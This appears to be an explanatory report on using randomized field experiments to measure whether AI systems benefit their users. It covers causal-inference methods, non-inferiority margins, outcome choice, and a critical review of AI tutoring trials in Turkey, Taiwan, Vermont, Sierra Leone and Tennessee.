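# Field experiments as evidence that deployed AI systems benefit their users

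## What it takes to show that an AI system benefits its users

In a field experiment on an AI system, researchers give randomly chosen people access to the system where they ordinarily work, learn or live, and compare them with people who did not get access, to find out whether using it makes people better off. Randomized experiments have a long tradition in agriculture and medicine, but economists have taken them up in large numbers only recently. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than a billion people using standalone AI systems each month, so even a small average effect per person adds up to a large total.

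In this report, an AI system is *harmless* if it leaves people no worse off, within a stated margin, than they would have been without it, and *beneficial* if it leaves them better off. Both definitions depend on a comparison with what would have happened without the system, which the usual safety tests don't include.

### What safety tests leave open

Developers test for safety mostly by examining a model's replies. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. TruthfulQA, for example, checks for false statements, and HarmBench covers 510 kinds of harmful behavior. The results have improved a great deal. Laukkonen and colleagues report that early language models rejected almost no harmful requests and that current ones reject more than 97%. But benchmarks don't measure what happens to the people who use a model, such as whether they pass an exam or recover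 from an illness. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the evaluations that AI regulation relies on, which largely compare AI systems with each other and often miss their effects on users.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on training assistants, gives the extreme case of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which would be harmless but completely useless. This assistant would pass almost any test for harmful output. But by the definition above it might not count as harmless, since a school that replaced a working tutor with it would leave its pupils worse off.

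The habit of treating helpfulness and harmlessness as separate aims has a practical origin. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an AI assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and defined a helpful assistant as one that always tries to do what is in people's best interests. They recognized that one criterion would cover both aims if being harmed were never in anyone's interest and failing to serve someone's interest always counted as harming them. They kept both because, in practice, they found it easier to distinguish actively harming someone from withholding a benefit.

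Researchers then built this separation into the training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had one set of paid raters ask a model for help and pick the better of two replies. Other raters tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the worse reply. The researchers used these choices to train preference models, which predict what a rater would choose. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of data scored much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture largely solved this, especially in bigger models, but *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that models trained on both aims still do not consistently match the specialized ones.

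None of this work measured benefit or set out to. Bai and colleagues let the raters decide what "helpful" meant, and the raters judged replies immediately. Someone who prefers one explanation of fractions to another does not know whether a pupil who reads it will be able to add fractions a month later.

Developers have since become more explicit about wanting their systems to benefit users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of how the company intends its Claude models to behave, calls for helpfulness that reflects care for people's "deep interests" and says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. Newer benchmarks try to score good behavior as well as bad. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), experts help define desirable and harmful behaviors, and a judge checks completed conversations for them. This comes closer to measuring benefit,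 but it still assesses the conversation rather than what happened to the person afterward.

### The missing comparison

Suppose a pupil uses an AI tutor for a term and her mathematics score rises by 0.3 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out scores are, which serves as a common unit for effect sizes). Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because she also had a teacher and did her homework. The benefit of the tutor is her score with it minus the score she would have had without it. Statisticians write the two scores as $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ for person $i$, so that the effect on her is

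$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

Only one of these scores ever exists. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and Athey and Imbens (2016) start from that phrase in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*.

Comparing users with non-users is not enough to show that an AI tutor helps. Pupils who choose to use the tutor may be keener than the rest, or further behind. In either case, the non-users' scores are a poor guide to what the users would have scored without it.

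A lottery removes the problem. If chance alone determines who gets the tutor, the two groups differ only by chance beforehand, and the average score of the control group can stand in for the missing average. The difference between the group averages is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect. Its standard error, which measures how far the luck of the draw may have thrown the estimate off, depends on the variance of scores ($s^2$) and the number of people ($N$) in the treated and control groups:

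$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_t^2}{N_t} + \frac{s_c^2}{N_c}}.$$

In a reasonably large trial, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at that level.

The lottery lets researchers estimate only an average effect. As Athey and Imbens point out, nobody observes the same person's outcome both with and without the system, so the spread of individual effects is generally impossible to estimate. An average gain of 0.06 SD could mean that every pupil gained 0.06, or that half gained 0.32 and the other half lost 0.20. Researchers can compare averages for subgroups, such as weaker and stronger pupils, but a trial cannot show that every user benefited. The estimate also assumes that one person's access does not affect anyone else's outcome. Spillovers, which are effects on people who were not assigned the system,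 can violate this assumption.

A trial also needs to specify what people would use without the AI system. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), written for people who build AI tools for poorer countries, notes that the alternative may be a human teacher, a paper form or an ordinary scripted chatbot. If the control group gets nothing, the trial measures the combined effect of the AI, the tablet it runs on and the extra hour of practice. An active control, such as the same software with the AI switched off, isolates the AI's effect. A ministry deciding whether to buy the whole package may want the combined effect, while a developer may want the effect of the AI alone. People in control groups increasingly have their own chatbots, so a trial may compare one AI system with another, and a finding of no difference could then mean that both work.

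### Being offered a system and using it

People who win the lottery do not always use what they won. Researchers therefore distinguish two effects.

The *intention-to-treat effect* (ITT) is the average effect of being offered the system, whether or not people used it:

$$ITT = \bar{Y}_{\text{offered}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}.$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average outcome. Everyone stays in the group the lottery assigned them to, so the comparison remains fully randomized. Dropping the people who never logged in would reintroduce selection bias, because people who use the system may differ in other ways from those who don't.

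The *treatment-on-the-treated effect* (TOT) is the estimated effect on those who used the system because they were offered it. With $p$ for the share of each group that used the system,

$$TOT = \frac{ITT}{p_{\text{offered}} - p_{\text{control}}}.$$

Suppose that offering pupils an AI tutor raises their average scores by 0.06 SD, that 30% of those pupils use it, and that nobody in the control group can get it. The estimated effect on users is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20 SD. If 10% of the control group use the same tutor anyway, the divisor falls to 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 and the estimate rises to 0.30 SD.

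The reasoning behind the division goes as follows. Some people would use the system with or without an offer, some would never use it, and some use it only if they get the offer. Economists call the last group *compliers*. The ITT is an average over all these people, weighted by how common each kind is. If the offer does nothing for those whose behavior it does not change, their contribution is zero, and what remains is the effect on compliers multiplied by their share. Dividing by the share undoes the multiplication. (The argument also needs some compliers to exist, and nobody whom the offer puts off using the system.)

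This calculation depends on the assumption that the offer affects outcomes only by changing whether people use the system. Textbooks such as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) call this the *exclusion restriction*. It can easily fail in a school. If teachers in the AI group also get two days of training, and the training alone raises every pupil's score by 0.02 SD, then only 0.04 of the 0.06 SD comes from the tutor. The true effect on users is about 0.13 SD, not 0.20, because the division turns the 0.02 SD from training into an error of about 0.07 SD. The ITT is still correct as the effect of the whole offer.

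Some critics doubt that the effect on compliers, which econometricians call the LATE, is worth knowing. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) quotes the economist Angus Deaton as saying, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". Researchers can't fully identify the compliers, and a different offer would produce different ones. Defenders reply that compliers are the only people whose average effect the data can credibly estimate. The objection is much weaker when the control group has no access to the system, because the compliers are then the people who used it. A school or hospital deciding whether to provide a system cares more about the ITT anyway, while a person deciding whether to use one cares more about the TOT.

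### Better, no worse, or undecided

Drug regulators have long had to distinguish "this works better" from "this is not materially worse", and their rules apply to trials of AI systems too. To show benefit, a trial needs a *superiority* result, in which the whole 95% confidence interval lies above zero. To show harmlessness, it needs a *non-inferiority* result, in which the whole interval lies above $-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest loss the researchers consider negligible. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets out both rules and notes that each carries a 2.5% risk of a false positive.

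Take a margin of -0.05 SD and three invented trials of an AI tutor.

| 95% confidence interval (SD) | All above 0? | All above -0.05? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.02, 0.10] | Yes | Yes | Beneficial and harmless |
| [-0.03, 0.09] | No | Yes | Harmless; benefit not shown |
| [-0.20, 0.15] | No | No | Neither shown |

A newspaper would report the trials with intervals of [-0.03, 0.09] and [-0.20, 0.15] as "no significant difference", but a school can learn much more from the first, which rules out any loss larger than 0.03 SD. The second is compatible with both serious harm and a substantial gain.

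Much of the contrast comes from the number of pupils. With individual assignment, equal groups and no other adjustments, the formula for the standard error implies about 2,130 pupils per group for [-0.03, 0.09] and only about 250 per group for [-0.20, 0.15]. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of trials in remote medicine, points out that cutting the number of participants makes an insignificant result more likely without making the groups any more equal. Yet Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a nonsignificant result and estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles treat it as a sign of no effect. The difference between a nonsignificant result and evidence of no effect matters for reading the Kenyan clinic trial,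 which belongs with the other medical trials.

AI trials are often small. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about studies of how AI access changes human performance, and the median study had 110 participants. If 110 people are split evenly and analyzed in the same simple way, the interval extends about 0.37 SD to either side of the estimate. Such a study could rule out a harm larger than 0.05 SD only if the estimated gain exceeded 0.32 SD. Adjusting for earlier test scores would narrow the interval, while cluster randomization (assigning whole classrooms, for example) would usually widen it. Many of these studies were about misuse rather than benefit, but a trial of about a hundred people will rarely be enough to show whether an everyday tool with modest effects helps its users.

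The margin is a judgment that researchers have to commit to before they see the data. A loss of 0.05 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 48th percentile. Statistics can't settle whether a school should accept that risk in return for, say, a lighter load on teachers. A system can also meet the standard for harmlessness while doing real harm, as long as the harm is small. With this margin, an interval of [-0.04, -0.01] would meet the standard even though the evidence indicates that the pupils are worse off. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes such a case among its worked examples.

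Careless work generally makes it harder to show that a treatment is better and easier to show that it is no worse, because sloppy measurement and poor compliance tend to make two groups look alike. The EMA regards this as a crucial difference between the two kinds of claim. With AI systems, the obvious danger is low use. If only a fifth of people open an app and it worsens each user's outcome by 0.20 SD, the intention-to-treat effect is -0.04 SD, which is inside the margin. A large enough trial could then support the claim that the app is harmless, even though the harm to its users was four times what the margin allows. A claim of harmlessness ought therefore to hold for the people who used the system as well as for everyone offered it.

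### Which outcomes count

All of this works equally well for any outcome a researcher cares to measure, including trivial ones. A chatbot could be clearly superior at getting people to open it every morning. The usual outcomes, from the most distant from users' interests to the closest, are:

1. **Use.** How many people try the system, how often, and whether they come back. Software logs this automatically, which makes it a convenient target for A/B tests, a company's randomized comparisons of two versions of its product.
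2. **Satisfaction.** Whether people like the system, or think that it helped them.
3. **Performance with the tool.** The quality or speed of an essay, a program or a diagnosis while the AI is at hand.
4. **Ability without the tool.** What the person can do when the AI is gone.
5. **Life outcomes.** Health, earnings, qualifications, relationships.

The Center for Global Development has a similar framework with four levels: whether the AI system performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether it changes what they think, feel and do, and whether it improves real outcomes such as learning, illness or income. It warns that students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning much.

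It is especially important to distinguish users' performance with an AI tool from their ability without it, because the AI can do part of the task that the test was meant to measure. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that fluent or long-winded AI text may raise scores while the person's own capability stays the same. For example, the mark on an essay written with an AI assistant reflects the combined work of the writer and the assistant, so it is weaker evidence of the writer's ability than a mark on an essay written alone.

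Whether performance with the tool matters more than ability without it depends on the person. Anthropic suggests that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who needs a working script for the office may not want to learn programming, so for her, performance with the tool is most of the benefit. Ability matters more for a pupil, who is in school to acquire it.

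Life outcomes take years to appear, and by then the developer has usually replaced the version under study. So many other things also affect them that a trial needs a great many people to detect the effect of one piece of software. Most trials therefore measure a *surrogate outcome*, such as the quality of clinical notes, which stands in for the result people care about, such as recovery. The Center for Global Development thinks that no single surrogate reliably predicts long-term outcomes, and suggests combining several into an index. Even an index is only as good as the evidence linking it to the final result, and for new AI products that evidence will often not exist yet.

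### Three accounts of a person's interests

The ranking assumes that skill and health matter more than enjoyment or use, and not everyone would agree. In their 2021 account of alignment, Askell and colleagues left open whether an assistant should serve people's preferences, their idealized preferences, their wellbeing or something else. Researchers running a trial cannot leave the question open in the same way, because they have to choose what to measure.

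On one account, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. A trial based on this account would record what people set out to do and whether they managed it, whether they keep using the system once they know it, and what they would pay for it. Use and satisfaction would then be stronger evidence than their low rank suggests. But people can want things out of habit or ignorance, so a careful trial would show participants their own results at the end, including any skills they had lost, and only then ask whether they would choose the system again.

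On another account, a person's interests lie in how her life feels to her. The trial would then ask people about their mood at random moments over several weeks, or about loneliness and stress. Asking only right after a chat would not be enough, because a pleasant chat may be followed by a worse evening.

The third account holds that some things, such as health, knowledge, skill and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. To measure these, a trial would need to use exams taken without the AI, medical records, or a count of hours spent with friends. Laukkonen and colleagues draw on research that treats flourishing as a combination of physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. They also warn that a developer who optimizes for such a list may impose its own idea of the good life. They propose that users and communities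 set the goals themselves, which brings back much of the preference account.

Whether we judge benefit by preferences, mood, or a list of objective goods often makes little difference. A system that helps a patient control his diabetes probably does well on all three. A chatbot companion is a harder case. A lonely man might be willing to pay to keep one, feel better in the evenings, and gradually stop calling his friends. He would be better off by his preferences and his mood, but arguably worse off by the list of objective goods. A larger experiment could measure these effects more precisely, but it couldn't determine which standard to use.

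Researchers can measure all three outcomes and report them separately, provided they name the main one in advance. Otherwise they may be tempted to test all of them and report only those that improved. If the outcomes are unrelated and the system has no effect, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level is about 14%.

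## Trials in schools and universities

The trial that raised the most doubts about AI in schools took place in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reported on nearly a thousand pupils who practiced mathematics in three groups. One group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. The control group had no AI. According to PsyPost's news report on the trial, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils came from about fifty classrooms and had four ninety-minute sessions.

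During practice, pupils using GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the control group's, and those using GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had practiced with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, roughly the difference between a class average of 60 and one of 50. GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss but produced no clear gain.

Someone who looked only at the practice grades would have recommended both tools. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, noted that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, so their own reports would also have been misleading. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" and so missed the practice the sessions were meant to give them.

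This trial showed that one way of offering a 2023 model harmed learning over a few sessions. People often cite it as proof that AI harms learning, but it provides little evidence about a tutor built on a current model. The concern has continued since GPT-4, though. A FutureEd article describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning.

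Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish trial, have since tested a way to make an AI tutor more useful. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, written with Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a five-month Python course they ran for high-school students in Taipei in 2025. All students had the same materials and AI tutor, which held back answers until a student had made an effort. The control group worked through problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the treated group, software chose the difficulty of each problem. It estimated what a student had mastered from how many serious attempts she needed and how well she used the tutor. It then simulated many sequences of problems and picked the next problem from the sequence with the best predicted result.

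On a written exam without devices, the treated students scored 0.15 SD higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). Treated and control students completed about the same number of problems, and Chung and colleagues attribute the extra learning to treated students spending more time and effort on each one.

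This is a good result, but it doesn't refute the Turkish one. Both groups had the chatbot, so the 0.15 SD gain comes from choosing problems well, and the trial cannot show whether the students would have learned more or less without a chatbot. The students were also volunteers, as The Hechinger Report pointed out. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 who enrolled and excludes dropouts and suspected cheats, among others.

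### A test one week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, came closer to retesting an unrestricted chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They chose at random which students could use AI, in most cases ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, the students returned, not having been told to expect more tests, and took another test and wrote another essay, both without AI. The study took place in supervised computer labs, so it is not quite a field experiment.

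| Outcome | Was AI available? | Effect of being allowed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, first session | Yes | 0.34 SD |
| Test, first session | No | 0.28 SD |
| Essay, one week later | No | 0.24 SD |
| Test, one week later | No | 0.21 SD |

The first essay is a poor measure of learning. A detector flagged 22 percentage points more of the AI group's text as machine-written, so some of those students were handing in ChatGPT's work. The first test is also flawed, because students in the AI group were more likely to break its rules. Leaving out the rule-breakers lowers the effect from 0.28 SD to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on the method used to identify them. Nobody broke the rules on the delayed test a week later, so it is the most trustworthy of the four measures. It is also the closest to what a college cares about.

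The estimate is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.068 implies a confidence interval of about -0.02 to 0.44 SD. The result is still far from a 17% loss, and with the 0.05 SD margin from the invented trials above, it would count as evidence that access was harmless, though not quite as evidence of benefit.

These students may have done better than the Turkish pupils because of how they used the tool, which Contractor and Reyes emphasize. From the chat logs, they classified 61% of AI users as working with the AI, mostly to have concepts explained, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Gains faded among those who had it do the work. But students chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison isn't randomized, and 9% of the AI users is only about half a dozen people. The difference could also have arisen because the Middlebury students were older and academically strong, were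 learning facts and concepts rather than mathematical procedures, and could win money for correct answers. The fixed time limit mattered too, since students gained little by finishing early with ChatGPT's help, whereas at home they could have stopped studying.

Right after studying, the students with AI rated their own knowledge no higher than the control group rated theirs, even though they scored better. Pupils in the Turkish trial overrated what the AI had taught them, so self-reports did not accurately measure learning in either trial.

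### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a much larger trial in ordinary classrooms. It enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks guiding questions. The rest continued with standard lessons.

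The researchers asked teachers in the Gemini classrooms to use it in half of their weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. In these lessons the teacher introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, and then led a discussion. One pupil typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles at the next lesson. All teachers had received the same one-day training before the lottery. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing who had used Gemini.

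Pupils in the Gemini classrooms finished 0.258 SD ahead, with a confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488. By the usual standard this is a finding of benefit, and a large one for eight weeks. But the interval is wide, and the result depends on a choice of analysis. Fab AI, the education organization that led the evaluation, had written a plan before seeing the final scores. In Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics*, the evaluators named two main estimates and promised to interpret them jointly:

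- The first compares all 1,637 pupils who took the final test, with no adjustment for earlier scores. It came out at 0.216 SD, with an interval of about -0.06 to 0.49.
- The second covers the 1,423 pupils who took both tests and adjusts for their starting scores. It gave the 0.258 SD in the report's summary.

Google and Fab AI put the unadjusted estimate in an appendix table. The adjusted estimate is probably better, because the Gemini classrooms happened to start about 0.12 SD behind and the adjustment corrects for chance differences like this. Still, a reader who sees only the summary will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

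The trial's size is another reason for caution. The evaluators calculated that it could reliably detect effects of 0.257 SD or more. Given the precision it achieved, an estimate below about 0.23 SD would not have been statistically significant. If Gemini's true effect were 0.10 SD, the result of a trial like this would usually not be significant, and any significant positive estimate would be more than twice the true effect.

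Attrition was a smaller problem. Of the 1,547 pupils who took the first test, 124 had left by the last one, and another 214 had joined. The Gemini classrooms kept 93.3% of their original pupils and the others 90.7%. In the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register experiments, the researchers stated that attrition was not correlated with treatment, but a regression in their appendix shows a statistically significant difference in retention of about 3 percentage points. If the extra pupils who stayed in the Gemini classrooms were all at the top of the class, and scores follow a bell curve, removing them would lower the estimate by about 0.07 SD, to roughly 0.19. This is a worst case, and the true bias may be in the opposite direction, since in the control classrooms weaker pupils were more likely to leave than stronger ones.

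### Hours of use and years of learning

Google and Fab AI also estimated the effect on pupils who completed the 12 hours. Attendance records put their share at 69.0%. Dividing as for any treatment-on-the-treated effect gives

$$\frac{0.258}{0.690} \approx 0.37,$$

close to the reported 0.380 SD. The division is valid only if pupils who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing from Gemini. This is hard to believe. A pupil who attended for 11 hours would have to learn nothing from the AI, and one who attended for another hour would have to gain more than a third of a standard deviation.

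The researchers also estimated a gain of 0.016 SD per additional hour, which contradicts this assumption because 12 hours would then produce a gain of about 0.19 SD, half of 0.380. Both estimates come from the same difference between the same classrooms. The per-hour estimate spreads the gain evenly over all hours of use, including the many hours beyond 12 in some classrooms, while the 0.380 estimate attributes all of it to the pupils who reached 12 hours. The per-hour estimate is safer because the plan had defined exposure in hours, without a threshold, but it assumes that every hour has the same effect.

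The most quotable claim is that pupils gained "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years" of extra learning, for which Google and Fab AI cite research on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Chung and colleagues, who use work by the same economists, give a benchmark of 0.15 to 0.21 SD per school year. Dividing the 0.258 SD gain by 0.21 and 0.15 gives 1.2 and 1.7 years, matching the claim.

The arithmetic is right, but the range reflects only the uncertainty about how much pupils learn in a year. If the uncertainty about Gemini's effect is included, the gain could be anything from about seven weeks of a 52-week year (0.027 / 0.21) to more than three years (0.488 / 0.15). The benchmark also makes the same gain look larger where pupils learn less in a year. Chung and colleagues cite 0.20 to 0.30 SD per year for stronger systems such as Finland's, and at that rate 0.258 SD would equal 0.9 to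 1.3 years. In Sierra Leone, the control pupils who took both tests improved by only 0.007 SD over the term. Measured against their progress, Gemini's effect would equal dozens of terms of learning, which is absurd.

The pupils did not cover a year and a half of the syllabus in eight weeks. Google and Fab AI also describe the effect more plainly, as moving a pupil in the middle of the group up to about the 60th percentile. Chung and colleagues also converted their effect of 0.15 SD into schooling time, giving "six to nine months". Chung conceded to a reporter, in an article carried by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, that this was "not a perfect estimate".

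### Who gained in Sierra Leone

Stronger pupils gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's first mathematics score. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 SD for a pupil one standard deviation below. Google and Fab AI note that new classroom technology often widens gaps, and suspect that weak reading, low motivation and inexperience with computers held some pupils back. However, reading scores did not predict who gained.

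The difference between grades, reported only in the appendix, is more troubling. The effect was about +0.35 SD in grade 8 but -0.078 SD in grade 7, and the grade 7 result is statistically significant. If the grade 7 estimate is right, those pupils would have been slightly better off with their usual lessons. It may well be noise, because there were only 16 grade 7 classrooms and standard errors based on so few clusters tend to be too small. Still, a ministry extending the program would do well to start with grade 8.

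Pupils in the Gemini classrooms got tablets, pair work, and lessons with a set structure as well as a chatbot. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Teachers said that pupils rushed to class, which might reflect the novelty of the tablets as much as anything Gemini did. Some teachers used Gemini to prepare their lessons and said they had learned mathematics from it themselves. Google and Fab AI fairly describe the intervention as an integrated approach and not a technological fix. The 0.258 SD effect is for the whole package, and one can't tell how much a scripted quiz on the same tablets would have achieved.

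The pupils did at least use the AI for its intended purpose. Of all messages, 97.4% were in conversations about the lesson topic, and Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its replies. However, another Gemini model did the classifying, and the researchers could not link conversations to individual test scores because pupils shared devices.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The effect was much smaller in a two-year trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that Khan Academy added to its mathematics software. In each of 18 middle schools, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the daily sessions that the schools already ran for pupils who were behind. Pupils solved exercises matched to their level and could open a chat with the tutor, which gave hints but not answers.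 Khan Academy supplied data but did not design or run the trial.

Assigning a grade to Khanmigo raised its pupils' scores by about 0.06 SD per school year over both years, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year, when pupils practiced more. The estimate for both years has a standard error of 0.035, so its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The main pre-registered estimate, a gain of 1.26 national percentile ranks per term, is significant at the 5% level, although a method better suited to 53 clusters gives a p-value of 0.051. The evidence for a benefit is therefore decent but not overwhelming, and the benefit is small, though it may still be good value at about $15 per pupil per year.

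In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, focuses on a larger number, 0.14 SD. This is the second-year effect divided by the share of time that pupils in the assigned grades spent in the program, about 0.6. Many had left because their scores improved. The division assumes that pupils kept no benefit after leaving, and as Oreopoulos and Low point out, the figure is too high if they kept some. The calculation also resembles the Sierra Leone one in that it produces a larger number without adding evidence.

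Oreopoulos and Low could observe pupils' use of the tutor in the second year and found that it was very limited. About 96% of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

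In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but pupils wrote no more than before. Sal Khan told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the study had highlighted "how much motivation matters". Use can be even lower where pupils have less supervision. LA School Report describes a June study from a Stanford research center in which pupils were supposed to do two half-hour sessions with an AI tutoring program but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

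In Sierra Leone, by contrast, the average Gemini classroom logged about 15 hours in a term, because the teacher had made the chatbot part of the lesson. This may explain much of the difference between the two results, but the trials also differ in their pupils, tests and control groups. The Tennessee control group had better alternatives. In 14 of the 18 schools, control classes used their own practice software, such as IXL or Zearn, at least some of the time.

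To assess whether the AI contributed anything, Oreopoulos and Low compare their result with estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Students in the trial gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. Earlier research on the same software and test found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and nearly 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms. They conclude that the scores can be explained without any contribution from the AI.

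That inference is reasonable but weaker than it sounds, because the earlier estimates come from a quasi-experiment in other classrooms, without random assignment, and the interval around 0.007 runs from about zero to 0.015. The AI could have contributed nothing, or as much as the practice itself. Low use of Khanmigo makes a large contribution implausible, but the trial cannot measure that contribution because no group had Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

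### The same software with and without AI

In March 2026 a second trial in the same district filled this gap. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, built their own practice software, NUMI, and tested it with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils during a single mathematics class. All pupils had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions, and a randomly chosen group of them also had an AI tutor. The tutor offered a hint on how to start and, after a mistake, led the pupil through the problem step by step. Because the active control group had the same materials and lesson time, the comparison isolates the effect of adding the tutor.

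| Trial | What the treated group had | What the control group had | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | Gemini, shared devices, structured lessons | Usual lessons | The package |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Usual remedial work, often with other software | One program against a mixture of others |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | NUMI with an AI tutor | NUMI without it | The AI tutor |
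| Chung and colleagues | AI tutor, personalized problems | AI tutor, fixed problems | The choice of problems |

The researchers also randomized which of two topics each pupil practiced and whether pupils had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, a rule meant to give them a reason to seek help. A week later, everyone took a test on both topics. The unpracticed topic served as a check, because if the AI group did better on that too, the difference would have to come from something other than the practice.

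The AI slowed pupils down. Without the three-in-a-row rule, pupils with the AI completed about one question fewer in the first exercise and took 1.6 minutes longer than pupils without it. Under the rule, pupils who had made a mistake were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right if they had the AI, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer. This last comparison may be biased despite the random assignment, because the AI also changed which pupils made mistakes.

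A week later, among pupils who had worked under the rule, 40.2% of the AI group answered the question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of the control group. The difference of about 3 percentage points has a p-value of 0.065, which implies a confidence interval from just below zero to about 6 points. The two groups did about equally well on the matching question about the unpracticed topic, as one would expect if the pupils had learned from the AI. Without the rule, the AI had almost no effect on the delayed test.

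The cleanest comparison in this group of trials shows a small gain of 3 points, which might be zero. It is also the most favorable of several comparisons the researchers could have emphasized. They had a good reason to choose it, because the AI left pupils less time for the second exercise, which made those results hard to interpret. But a teacher would want to count the exercises pupils never reached against the AI. Still, 3 points is about as much as pupils without AI gained from practicing the first exercise at all, and it came from a single class period.

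The three-in-a-row rule shows that measures inside the software can mislead. It raised the share of pupils who got three answers in a row right on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on what they knew a week later. A company that judged its product by how many pupils reached "mastery" would have overestimated how much the rule helped them learn.

Even NUMI does not fully isolate the effect of AI. Pupils with the tutor got an interactive walkthrough after a mistake, while the others got a page with the solution. A walkthrough scripted by a teacher might have produced some of the same benefit, and testing this would require a third group.

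Differences between control groups also make averages across trials hard to interpret. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found a mean effect of 0.19 SD, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.29. Some of these studies compared AI with nothing, others with human tutors or note-taking, and many tested specially built tutors. The average is evidence that AI tools for learning tend to help in trials, but it doesn't estimate how much a particular school would gain by buying one.

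### Adding people to the software

If low use is the main obstacle, schools could pay people to supervise pupils' use of the software. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, did this with Khan Academy in India. They concluded that the limit on such software is whether a school is organized to keep pupils using it productively, rather than the technology or the content. Monitors and structured lessons may also explain much of the Sierra Leone result. But more use does not guarantee more learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in American elementary schools in which children whom human tutors encouraged to use an AI-supported reading program used it more but read no better.

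AI can also advise a human tutor instead of teaching pupils directly. In a trial that Oreopoulos and Low also describe, tutors who received live suggestions from a language model raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and the least experienced tutors improved most.

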